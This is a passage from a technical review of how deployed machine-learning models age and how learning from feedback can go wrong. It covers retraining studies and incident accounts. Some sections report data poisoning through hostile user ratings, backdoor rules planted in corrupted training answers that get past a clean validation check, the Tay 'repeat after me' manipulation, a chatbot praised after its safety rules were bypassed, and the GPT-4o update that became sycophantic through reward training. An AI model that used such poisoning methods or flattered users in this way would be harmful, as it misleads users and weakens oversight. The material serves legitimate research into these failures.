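Random noise in the inputs did less damage. With noise in 40% of the records, Leveraging Bagging fell from 89% to 61%, and the defence raised it to 90%. But on clean data, the same defence lowered the Hoeffding tree from 94% to 69%.

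Drift alarms did not identify the wrong labels either. The Early Drift Detection Method raised 13 alarms for the Hoeffding tree on clean data and 13 with 40% wrong labels. Nwokoye and colleagues report that none of the alarms in the label experiments coincided with a corrupted record. That count of zero is puzzling because there were also alarms when every training label was wrong, and any alarm in that case would seem to coincide with a corrupted record.

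The experiments used one dataset, and Nwokoye and colleagues leave repeated runs and significance tests to future work. They also cite earlier research on malware detectors in which mislabeling 2% to 5% of the training data did substantial damage.

### A model that learns overnight from its own work

Wrong lessons can also come from polite users or from a model's own assessment of its work. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied both in 127 simulated runs of up to a year. Most runs used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters as a shopping assistant in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day the model attempted 30 purchases, and a simulated user reacted to each one. A judge then chose which attempts to learn from. Overnight, the system trained a small set of added weights on those attempts and on recent lessons from earlier nights, leaving the original model unchanged.

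In the morning, the model took a test of 50 shopping tasks that never appeared in training. The score, from 0 to 100, measured how well its purchases matched the requests. The test stayed the same, so scores from different days are comparable.

Kongsilp compared several judges. One used the shop's score, the true outcome, which a deployed assistant would not normally have. Another used the simulated user's intended verdict, read without error. In other runs, the model judged its own attempts, with or without the user's words. Kongsilp also built a separate language model, here called the feedback reader, which classified the user's reaction without seeing the purchase. It stayed frozen during each run, but Kongsilp improved it twice between experiments.

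| Judge | Mean score on day 14 | Mean score later |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 62–63 | 62 on day 60; 61 after a year (one run) |
| User's verdict, read without error | 42 | |
| Model's own judgment | 27 | |
| Model's own judgment plus the user's words | 15–23 | 5 after a year |
| Feedback reader, version 1 | 40 | |
| Feedback reader, version 2 | 23 | |
| Feedback reader, version 3 | 45 | 15 on day 60 |
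| No learning | 14 | |

The ranges cover separate experiments, and most means are over five runs. Versions 2 and 3 had a more realistic user, who might be vague, be polite about failures, or move on without comment.

Self-judging looked successful after a week, when the models that judged themselves without the user's words averaged 55, not far below the 62 reached with the true outcome. By day 14, all nine self-judging runs in this experiment had fallen below their day-7 scores and were no longer reliably better than a model that had never learned.

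The gains did not last, and a test that ended after the first week would have missed the decline. In the year-long runs, models that judged themselves with the user's words reached an average of 52 around day 6. By day 14 they had fallen to 15, their starting score, and after a year they averaged 5, with three of the five at 0. Kongsilp also tried four designs for the added weights, some meant to protect earlier learning. All four averaged between 46 and 53 on day 7 and between 26 and 38 a week later.

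### Thanks for a failed attempt

With the realistic user, two of the five runs of version 2 of the feedback reader reached 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered.

On the first night, each of these three learned from between one and three failed attempts for which the user had politely thanked the assistant. In one case the model had bought nothing, and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. The reader gave this reaction the highest possible score, with a confidence of 0.92. Counting each lesson only once in the nightly training, and waiting for five new lessons before training, reduced collapses from three to two.

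For version 3, Kongsilp split the reader's decision into two questions: whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result and, if so, how favourable it was. On recorded reactions, version 3 misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for version 2. But it also recognised fewer real approvals, accepting 59% of plain statements of acceptance, down from 70%.

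Four of the five runs with version 3 scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single example of politely giving up on the first night. The other four also declined later, to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures.

These runs had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the true outcome was the judge, so the stricter reader resembles a tighter clipping limit. It is unclear whether the shortage of lessons caused the decline. Some runs with version 1 learned even less and still kept their gains, but only over 14 days. Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to find out.

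### The share of failures among the lessons

Across 97 runs of 14 days each, models with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on the final exam (correlation −0.81). The number of lessons mattered less. When the user's verdict was read without error, three runs reached scores of 54 to 61 after at most seven lessons each, and none of those lessons was a failed attempt.

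The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed fails at almost every attempt. Suppose a judge accepts half of all successful attempts and 5% of all failed ones. On a day when 6 of 30 attempts succeed, it accepts 3 successes and about 1.2 failures on average, so 29% of the lessons are bad. When 24 attempts succeed, only 2% are bad. When none succeed, every lesson is bad, even though the judge's error rates are the same. This could also explain why collapsed models did not recover.

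The correlation also comes mostly from differences between judges. It weakens to −0.61 without the runs that used the true outcome. Among the self-judging runs, where 17% to 47% of the lessons were failures, it only weakly separates good runs from bad ones.

The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a feedback reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 collapsed. These models learned at most six lessons on the first night, so one failed attempt made up at least a sixth of the training.

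"Collapse" here means that a model mostly stopped completing purchases, so the results may not carry over to subtler skills. Before any learning, the model bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of its 15 permitted steps. After 14 days of learning with the true outcome as judge, it bought something in 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. The collapsed models bought something in 4%.

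The comparison between judges isn't perfectly fair either. With every judge except the true outcome, the system got a second attempt after a failure and trained on the resulting pairs of worse and better attempts. This extra training may explain some of the gap. Kongsilp also designed the simulated shopper and built version 3 after seeing version 2 fail. The instructions for labelling version 3's training data included an example almost identical to one of the polite give-ups.

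### Users who cannot see the result

The simulated shopper always knew whether the purchase was right. To remove that advantage, Kongsilp then used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer cannot see. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the customer, who might sincerely thank the assistant for cancelling all their flights when the cancellation had not gone through.

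The feedback reader interpreted the customer's thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted had failed. After 30 days of learning from these conversations, the share of exam tasks completed by the model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23% to 4%. A better reader could not have solved this, because the customer's words contained no information about the hidden database.

When the same model learned only from successes confirmed by the true outcome, its overall score still fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its retail score fell from 11% to 6%. On telephone-service tasks, which it never practised, its score fell from 32% to 10%.

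These results come from three runs per condition and small exams. The final difference between 4% and 13% is not statistically significant, and Kongsilp treats most changes of less than 10 percentage points as noise. The experiment also had no comparison run without learning.

Real users can also mislead a model by praising an answer it should not have given. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a conversation in which a user responded positively after getting a chatbot to bypass its safety rules. A system that learned from that reaction would reinforce the harmful behaviour.

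### Keeping a judge fixed or refreshing it

Kongsilp froze the feedback reader so that the learner could not change how the system evaluated it. But a frozen evaluator can become less reliable when the learner changes. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose better ways of training other language models. Testing each proposal would have required a full training run, so a feedback model predicted the benefit from records of earlier experiments. The learner trained on these predictions.

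In one version, the feedback model kept the same 100 records throughout. In the other, the researchers regularly carried out the proposals it currently rated highest and added the measured results to its records. The model's weights stayed frozen in both versions.

Accuracy here is how often the feedback model put two proposals in the right order, where 50% is chance. With fixed records, its accuracy fell from 72% to 37%, so by the end it favoured the worse proposal more often than the better one. With refreshed records, its accuracy stayed at 61% or above. The learner's proposals differed between the versions, but that does not explain the whole gap, because the feedback model also did worse with the old records when it scored the same late proposals with both sets. It ranked 46% of the pairs correctly with the old records and 61% with the refreshed ones.

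For the judge, this is virtual drift, because the relation between a proposal and its real benefit stays the same while the learner keeps moving towards proposals that the old records do not cover. Training also pushes the learner towards whatever the judge overrates. In one group of tasks, the judge predicted a benefit from a change that made the trained model worse. With fixed records, the share of proposals for this change in that group rose from 30% to 79%. It fell to 8% after the first refresh added the real result.

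The choice of experiments for the refresh mattered as well. All the following figures are average improvements in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

| Records available to the feedback model | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| 100 at the start, 100 more from the highest-rated proposals during training | 17.1 |
| 200 at the start, none added later | 14.8 |
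| 100 at the start, 100 more from randomly chosen proposals during training | 10.8 |

With the same number of experiments, refreshing with random proposals was worse than not refreshing at all. Lin and colleagues attribute this to random selection missing the overrated proposals that training was about to reinforce.

Kongsilp's frozen reader showed no such decline when tested on 302 recorded reactions, classifying 82.6% correctly at the start and 82.8% after 14 days. But because the reactions were the same each time, the test could show whether the reader had changed, not whether it still suited the learner's current work. Checking whether a reader is still reliable requires new cases with known outcomes.

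Together, the two studies support keeping a judge fixed between updates and basing those updates on measured outcomes. Updating the judge from the learner's own verdicts would reintroduce the weakness of self-judging, and updating it from users' thanks would miss whatever the users could not see. Neither study tested a separate judge whose weights are also updated continuously.

A small number of checks can be enough. Between two stages of training, Lin and colleagues added 69 real experiments, while the feedback model scored more than 14,000 proposals. In Kongsilp's customer-service runs, comparing 20 accepted conversations with the database would have revealed about 16 failures. This remedy requires that someone can measure the true outcome in at least some cases, including the highest-rated ones.

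### Ratings from hostile users

Some users may give false feedback on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated users who rewarded false answers, then trained language models with about 7 billion parameters on those users' ratings. When 10% of 2,000 ratings were hostile, the main model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of two-option questions, compared with 5% before. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so that test would not have revealed the damage.

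The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. In an experiment with false financial news, adding 100 hostile ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate of false answers from 34% to 73%. Adding correct readings to the running average would dilute the false ones, but Hillel and colleagues suggest that dilution fails here because most honest ratings concern other subjects. Similarly, 100 false readings for one street would still distort that street's estimate if the city added sensors elsewhere. A service with many honest users may therefore be no safer than a small one.

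The effect was much weaker when the model answered freely. With up to 5,000 ratings, 40% of them hostile, the false claims about the invented animal and the news did not take hold in these answers. With 10,000 ratings, half of them hostile, they appeared in 16%. Insecure programming habits spread more easily, appearing in 60% of answers to open programming tasks after only 200 hostile ratings. Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, and commercial systems may have safeguards that the open models in the study lacked. They cite OpenAI's account of excessive flattery in GPT-4o as a sign of the risks of learning from users.

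### False reference answers and checks that miss them

A system that checks its updates against reference answers depends on those answers being right. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that improves by rewriting its own instructions and keeps a new version only if it scores higher on a validation set. The researchers corrupted 30% of 400 training answers so that questions containing a certain marker had a false answer, but left the validation set clean.

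In a short-answer task, the agent adopted the false rule in all three runs. It gave the false answer to all 200 test questions with the marker and to none of the 200 without it. In the one run compared directly with an agent trained on clean data, it answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly, against 171 for the clean-data agent. In a spreadsheet task with 25% corrupted training answers, the agent did not keep an exact version of the rule in any of the three runs, partly because the step that drafts new instructions tended to generalise and lose the details.

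The clean validation set gave only limited protection. The rule has no effect on ordinary questions, so it need not lower the validation score, and the system can adopt it together with an unrelated improvement. In a smaller experiment with 10 of 100 training answers corrupted, a clean validation set kept the rule out, but the system adopted it when 5% of the validation answers were also corrupted. These two results each come from a single run, so they do not establish how much corruption a validation set can tolerate.

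Checks on individual training stages can miss a combined effect. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, put small amounts of bad data into two successive stages of language-model training. Bad data in the first stage alone seemed harmless by the end, because clean training in the second stage suppressed the unwanted behaviour. But in one setting, corrupting 0.5% of the safety examples in the first stage and up to 1% of the data in the second made the behaviour appear almost every time. Corrupting only the second stage took 2% of its data to have the same effect. With a different method in the second stage, corrupting 5% of that stage's data had little effect unless the first stage also contained bad data.

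Sanderson and colleagues studied separate training stages, not a continuous stream, but small effects have many more opportunities to accumulate in a system that updates every night. Even the clipped average, which moves at most 0.5 per step, can shift by 100 in 200 steps if every reading is false and far too high. If each version is compared only with the one before it, the largest visible change will be 0.5.

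## Replays of past records: how fast models age and how often to retrain

Researchers can estimate how quickly a model ages without deploying it. They take several years of dated records, train a model on the earliest part, and run it on the rest in order, as if each record had just arrived. They then repeat the run to see what weekly, yearly or no retraining would have achieved. Unlike a synthetic stream, the records contain whatever drift really happened.

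### The rules of a replay

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) applies this design to loans. The first model is trained on loans issued through 2009 and scores those issued in 2010. Any update chosen after the 2010 results takes effect only in 2011, and this cycle repeats until 2018. With regular retraining, the model for 2015 is trained on loans issued from 2012 through 2014.

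A replay also needs the date when each outcome became known. If it trains a model in January 2015 on the final outcome of a loan issued in December 2014, it uses a label that a live lender would not have yet. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) delayed each update until the 28-day outcome being predicted was known. They found that an earlier method without this delay gave overly optimistic results.

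Some comparisons ignore the order of time. In a fraud-detection study, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a model trained on the last of four test periods scored best by one measure in all four, but no live system could have used it in the first three. In the same study, a fixed model's F1 score, which combines missed frauds and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retraining reduced but did not stop the decline. Fraud also became slightly rarer, which tends to lower F1 even if a model separates fraud from honest payments as well as before.

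### Five years in a children's emergency department

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, replayed 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. The model estimates each child's probability of admission from what a nurse records when the child arrives. The researchers trained it on the first year of data, then ran it through the next five (July 2019 to June 2024) under ten retraining schedules.

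They used two main measures. The AUROC reflects how well the model ranks admitted children above those who went home. The daily bed error compares the number of admissions with the sum of the day's predicted probabilities of admission. For example, three children with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 count as 1.2 expected beds.

At a hospital that admits about 38 children a day, the AUROC without retraining fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and the bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the AUROC fell only from 0.851 to 0.838, and the bed error improved from 2.47 to 1.78. The table gives averages over the five years.

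| Retraining | AUROC | Daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Fortnightly | 0.843 | 2.61 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Half-yearly | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Retraining every two weeks or every month did about as well as retraining weekly, with no statistically significant difference. Longer intervals all led to significantly larger bed errors, although at two months the gap was only 0.3 beds. Computing time hardly matters here, since one retraining takes about five minutes on the four graphics processors the researchers used.

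Retraining less often sometimes gave a smaller bed error. Half-yearly retraining had a smaller error than quarterly, and two-yearly a smaller one than yearly. A three-yearly schedule retrains only once in a five-year replay, so its result depends heavily on when that happens. Drift increased sharply from January 2022, when COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia, and retraining shortly before that would have helped much less than retraining shortly after. Repeating each schedule with different starting dates would show how much of the difference between schedules is due to chance.

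The bed errors also look too small for single days. The weekly model's mean squared error per child was 0.113, so with 187 visits a day, chance alone should make the daily total wrong by about 3.7 beds on average, if the children's outcomes are independent. Over- and underestimates within a week may cancel out in the published figures. If so, managers would see larger errors on individual days, but the comparison between schedules would still hold.

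Models age at different speeds, partly because of how developers train them. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares training methods for clinical models at two American hospital systems. Models trained with TransGLM lost about 6% of their performance within two years at both systems. After eight years, they had lost 18% at the first and 25% at the second. Models trained with Maximin lost less than 2% over eight years at the second system, but they started with the lowest worst-case AUROC, 0.731.

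### Why ranking can look sound when the probabilities are wrong

In the Perth replay, retraining every three years gave the same AUROC as retraining weekly, but more than twice the error in the bed forecast. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The bed forecast also needs calibration, which means that about 40% of the children given a 40% probability of needing admission do need it.

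Suppose that each day a model gives 100 children a 10% probability of admission and another 50 children a 40% probability. It predicts 10 + 20 = 30 admissions, which is right at first. Later the true rates rise to 15% and 50%, so the hospital admits 15 + 25 = 40 children a day, ten more than the model predicts. But the second group still has the higher risk and the higher score, so the AUROC falls only from 0.71 to 0.70.

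*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), another replay by the same group, shows an even clearer split between AUROC and bed error. The researchers trained a model on visits to a general hospital in Perth in 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 later visits, up to 2023. The fixed model's AUROC averaged 0.875, higher than the 0.860 on its original data, but its average bed error grew from almost zero to 7.42.

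Half-yearly retraining reduced the bed error to 4.02 and quarterly retraining to 4.48 (the paper's abstract swaps these figures). In the first and third quarters of each year, both models had learned from the same records, so Williams and colleagues used those quarters as a baseline for the others. On this comparison, the extra retraining changed the bed error by only 0.12 beds, with a confidence interval from −0.71 to 0.46. Quarterly retraining therefore had no measurable advantage, though the study cannot rule out a small one.

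The bed errors of both retrained models still rose over the six years, while their AUROC improved. One likely reason is that each retraining used every record since 2016, so by late 2023 the newest quarter made up only about 3% of the training data, too little to outweigh older admission patterns. But dropping old records also carries a risk. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes research on feedback loops in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone.

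Calibration can also fail when neither the inputs nor the outcome rate has visibly changed. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a fixed model on 152 later patients who did not differ significantly from the original patients in any of the model's inputs. The model discriminated well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its predicted probabilities were too extreme and too high on average. With so few patients, it is hard to tell whether the model had aged or had overfitted its training data from the start.

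### Correcting probabilities without retraining

If the ranking is still good, developers can adjust the probabilities and leave the rest of the model alone. Logistic recalibration replaces each probability $p$ with a new one, $p'$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The system estimates only $a$ and $b$ from recent outcomes. In the example with 150 children, $a=0.43$ and $b=1$ raise a predicted risk of 10% to 14.6% and one of 40% to 50.6%, so the expected number of admissions rises from 30 to 39.9. As long as $b$ is positive, the patients' ranking by risk stays the same.

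Levy and colleagues tested this on survival models for COVID-19 patients in New York hospitals. They trained the models on 7,346 patients from the first weeks of the pandemic, then replayed the records of 25,677 patients from the following two years. The 28-day survival rate rose from 77% in the early period to 89% in the later one, so a fixed model soon underestimated survival. The system checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new ones and updated the model when the average gap between predicted and observed survival exceeded 3 percentage points.

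Without updates, the main model's average gap was 11.9 points. Recalibration cut it to 1.6 points, and adjusting $a$ alone cut it to 2.1. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.758 to 0.755, so it would not have shown the benefit of updating. Over a wide range of decision thresholds, acting on the fixed model's predictions would have been worse than treating all patients alike.

### When updating makes a model worse

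A complete refit can discard useful information. Levy and colleagues also refitted a more complex model, XGBoost, on each window of 2,000 patients, with a free choice of inputs. This lowered its AUROC from 0.762 to 0.736. Adjusting only $a$ kept the AUROC at 0.759 and gave slightly better calibration than the refit.

Retraining on a small sample is riskier when the outcome is rare. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* tests updates to a screening score on four American surveys between 2017 and 2023. Refitting the score on 250 new labels lowered the median AUROC by about 0.04 in every survey and increased the squared error of the predicted probabilities. A sample of 250 typically contained only 19 to 27 suicide attempts, too few to estimate the weights of several inputs. Training on the immediately preceding survey instead of an older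 one did not reliably help either.

Even a huge stream can contain too few examples of some products or users. An advertising model may store a separate set of numbers for each one. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Staleness Aware Incremental Learning for CTR Prediction*, point out that if an update uses mainly new data, the numbers for any product or user absent from those data stay the same while the rest of the model changes. Predictions then get worse when that product or user returns. To prevent this, they mix old records containing the absent products or users into each update.

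Retraining retail forecasting models every few weeks worked better than retraining them as often as possible. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) reports that the best interval was three to four weeks on one set of sales records and eight to ten weeks on another. Forecasts of the whole range of likely sales, which shops need to decide how much spare stock to hold, did best with shorter intervals of about two and four weeks. These models learn from many products at once, so a few new sales figures for one product change little. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that never retraining was best for some series when the aim was stable forecasts.

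Monitoring can also reduce the number of updates. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises a six-year study of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. A monitoring system retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. These three updates were enough to make it better calibrated than the original model, which overestimated the risk.

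### Two models in use at Vanderbilt

Studying predictions saved from live use involves less guesswork than replaying past records. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, examined such predictions from two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

VSAIL predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, about one in 19 of the patients it flagged turned out to be a true case. In February 2021, that figure suddenly fell to one in 136 because the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader group of patients, among whom true cases were presumably rarer. In the original group, the figure was still about one in 22, so the model had not aged. Retraining it on the mixed data would have been the wrong response to a change in where the hospital used it.

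LACE+ predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Its calibration showed no trend for the first two and a half years, but in the last year there may have been fewer returns than predicted. Either the model was becoming miscalibrated or the hospital was getting better at preventing returns. The hospital uses LACE+ to judge its own quality of care, so recalibrating the model to local results would hide any real improvement.

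### Fresh data in advertising

Advertising models predict the probability that someone will click on an ad, and the system uses it to set bids. If a click is worth one dollar, predicting a 3% chance instead of the correct 2% makes each display seem worth three cents instead of two. Calibration therefore matters as much as ranking (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026, *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*).

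Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, published an influential early replay in their paper *Monolith*. They trained a model on five days of public click records and replayed the next two days with different update intervals. The AUROC was about 0.794 without updates, 0.7966 with updates every five hours, 0.7978 with hourly updates and 0.7980 with half-hourly updates. Updating every five hours achieved about two thirds of the gain from half-hourly updates, and going from hourly to half-hourly added almost nothing. In a live test on one of the company's own advertising models, continuous training raised the AUROC by 14% to 18%. It is unclear how much of this much larger gain depended on the comparison model's age.

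The replay made each label available at the end of its interval, but real clicks can arrive later. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that waiting for late clicks makes the model stale, while immediately counting every display without a click as a failure trains it on false labels. If people click on 2% of displays but only 80% of those clicks have arrived when training begins, the model learns a click rate of 1.6%. The fastest schedule may therefore do worse in use than in a replay.

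More recent models still age within days. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) kept a model's weights fixed but continued to give it each user's latest activity. Its advantage over the production system, measured by the error in its click probabilities, shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. At that rate, the 0.81% advantage in their main comparison would disappear in about 16 days, although the test covered delays of only zero to four days. The company now updates the model daily on the latest three days of data.

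Ovchinnikov and colleagues at the Russian company Yandex measured the effects of an old model and of old summaries of users' histories separately. Using a model six months out of date reduced the gain over the previous system by 3.40 points, while using summaries five days out of date reduced it by 0.38 points. They conclude that regular retraining is much more important than refreshing the summaries quickly, but they compared six months of ageing with five days. Per day of age, the loss was about 0.08 points for the summaries and about 0.02 for the model, so the result supports retraining every few months more clearly than it supports neglecting the summaries.

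### What the records leave out

A replay assumes that using the model would not have changed what happened. If Perth Children's Hospital had acted on the forecasts, staff might have opened more beds and then admitted children they would otherwise have sent home. The retrained models would have learned from those decisions, as in the feedback loops described earlier.

In a replay, each new model usually goes into use immediately, but a hospital may have to test and approve it first, so a weekly retraining schedule that looks best on past records may be impossible to keep. The best schedule can also change. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that the older a language model's test results were, the worse they predicted its later performance. A retraining interval chosen from pre-pandemic records could become outdated in the same way.

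Replaying past records also gives little evidence of how well a retraining schedule would work under faults or attacks that are absent from those records. Suppose a software error records one ward's admissions as discharges for ten days before anyone notices. A model that retrains every week learns from the false labels at least once, while one that retrains every year will probably receive the corrected records. If no such fault occurred in the replayed years, the replay shows the benefit of weekly retraining but not this harm. Researchers could measure the harm by inserting such faults into the records and running every schedule again.

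## Incidents and reports from deployed systems

Some failures appear only once people use a system, and few companies publish enough for outsiders to reconstruct what happened. Google Flu Trends, Microsoft's Tay, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Cursor's Composer are among the better-documented cases, but even in these, some of the causes are inferred.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used the volume of certain Google searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Google built it to predict the official figures before the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published them, usually after a delay of about two weeks.

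Google's developers chose the search terms for Flu Trends by comparing 50 million candidates with 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some match past flu figures by chance, or only because they also peak in winter. The developers removed some of these by hand, such as searches about high-school basketball. The model then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season. Google revised the model that year and kept the new version until October 2013, when it announced a few changes. Flu Trends therefore used live data, but Google revised it only periodically rather than training it continuously.

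The errors became widely known in February 2013, when *Nature* reported that Flu Trends' estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), a follow-up to an analysis in *Science*, notes that the overestimates were already present in the 2011–12 season. From 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

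CDC data three weeks old were a better guide to current flu levels than Google's live estimate. A forecast from older CDC figures and the time of year had a mean error 36% lower than that of Flu Trends. Adding the search data and correcting for Flu Trends' recent errors, which helped because one week's error predicted the next, made the mean error 52% lower than that of Flu Trends, so the searches did contain useful information. Google had the labels to recalibrate the model regularly, which could have largely repaired it, according to the *Science* analysis.

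The most likely cause is a change in Google's search service. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could increase flu-related searches even if flu cases did not rise. Searches about treating flu or distinguishing it from a cold also correlated closely with the model's errors. That correlation does not prove the cause, and Google never documented the model's 45 search terms, so outsiders could not check whether they included the affected searches. Media alarm may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but it cannot explain two years of overestimates.

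If the inference is right, Google had changed its measuring instrument, so the same number of searches now indicated less flu. A worn filter similarly changes what a sensor's voltage indicates.

### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter and two messaging services. Microsoft told users that Tay would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Ingram (2016) reported in *Fortune* that Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages, including a denial of the Holocaust. The posts were public, and Microsoft took the bot offline within about a day.

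Users clearly influenced what Tay posted. An article from *The Verge*, reproduced by Zeus News, notes that many of the worst of its more than 96,000 tweets were copied from users. Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and users of the message board 4chan shared this trick. But repeating a sentence does not show that the model had learned anything. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it is not publicly known whether Microsoft built in this command or Tay learned it from users.

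Tay also gave some offensive replies without the command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, whom it called the inventor of atheism. Tay may have learned such associations from other users that day, or it could equally have badly combined fragments of its original material, which included filtered public data.

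Microsoft first attributed the problem to learning, in a statement quoted by Ingram: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." It then blamed a coordinated effort by users to abuse the bot's "commenting skills". In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and admitted a critical oversight in preparing for this kind of attack.

If Tay's offensive replies came from a built-in command, Microsoft could have removed the command. If Tay learned from abuse, Microsoft would have needed to check users' messages before training on them, and if the source material was bad, it would have needed a cleaner starting dataset. Distinguishing these causes would require the time of every reply, the messages before it and the version of the model that produced it. If Tay had learned from the abuse, people who never used the command should have received more offensive replies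 as the day went on. The public evidence establishes only that users manipulated Tay's output, although Tay is often cited as an example of data poisoning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after training that included user feedback. OpenAI updated the model periodically, with five major updates since May 2024, and each release combined several separately tested changes.

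In one stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy (excessive flattery), and no release test measured it. OpenAI released the update anyway because test users had responded well.

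The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

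OpenAI says that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in the failure when combined. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably added to the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI had attributed the failure to too much weight on short-term feedback.

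A new signal can have this effect even if the old one still works. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for 20%, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever quality counts for less than two thirds of the reward. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs data, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed.

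Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, investigated the decision for the *New York Times*, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. The article is firmer about the cause than OpenAI's account, reporting that the company found it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

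Hill and Valentino-DeVries also raise doubts about the rollback. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, and described its answers as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the reporters say these included GG. Comparing HH with GG would therefore have measured only the latest increase in sycophancy. A comparison with an older frozen version could have shown more of the total change.

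Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. Those cases do not measure the harm done by HH, which was fully deployed for only a few days.

### Cursor's coding models

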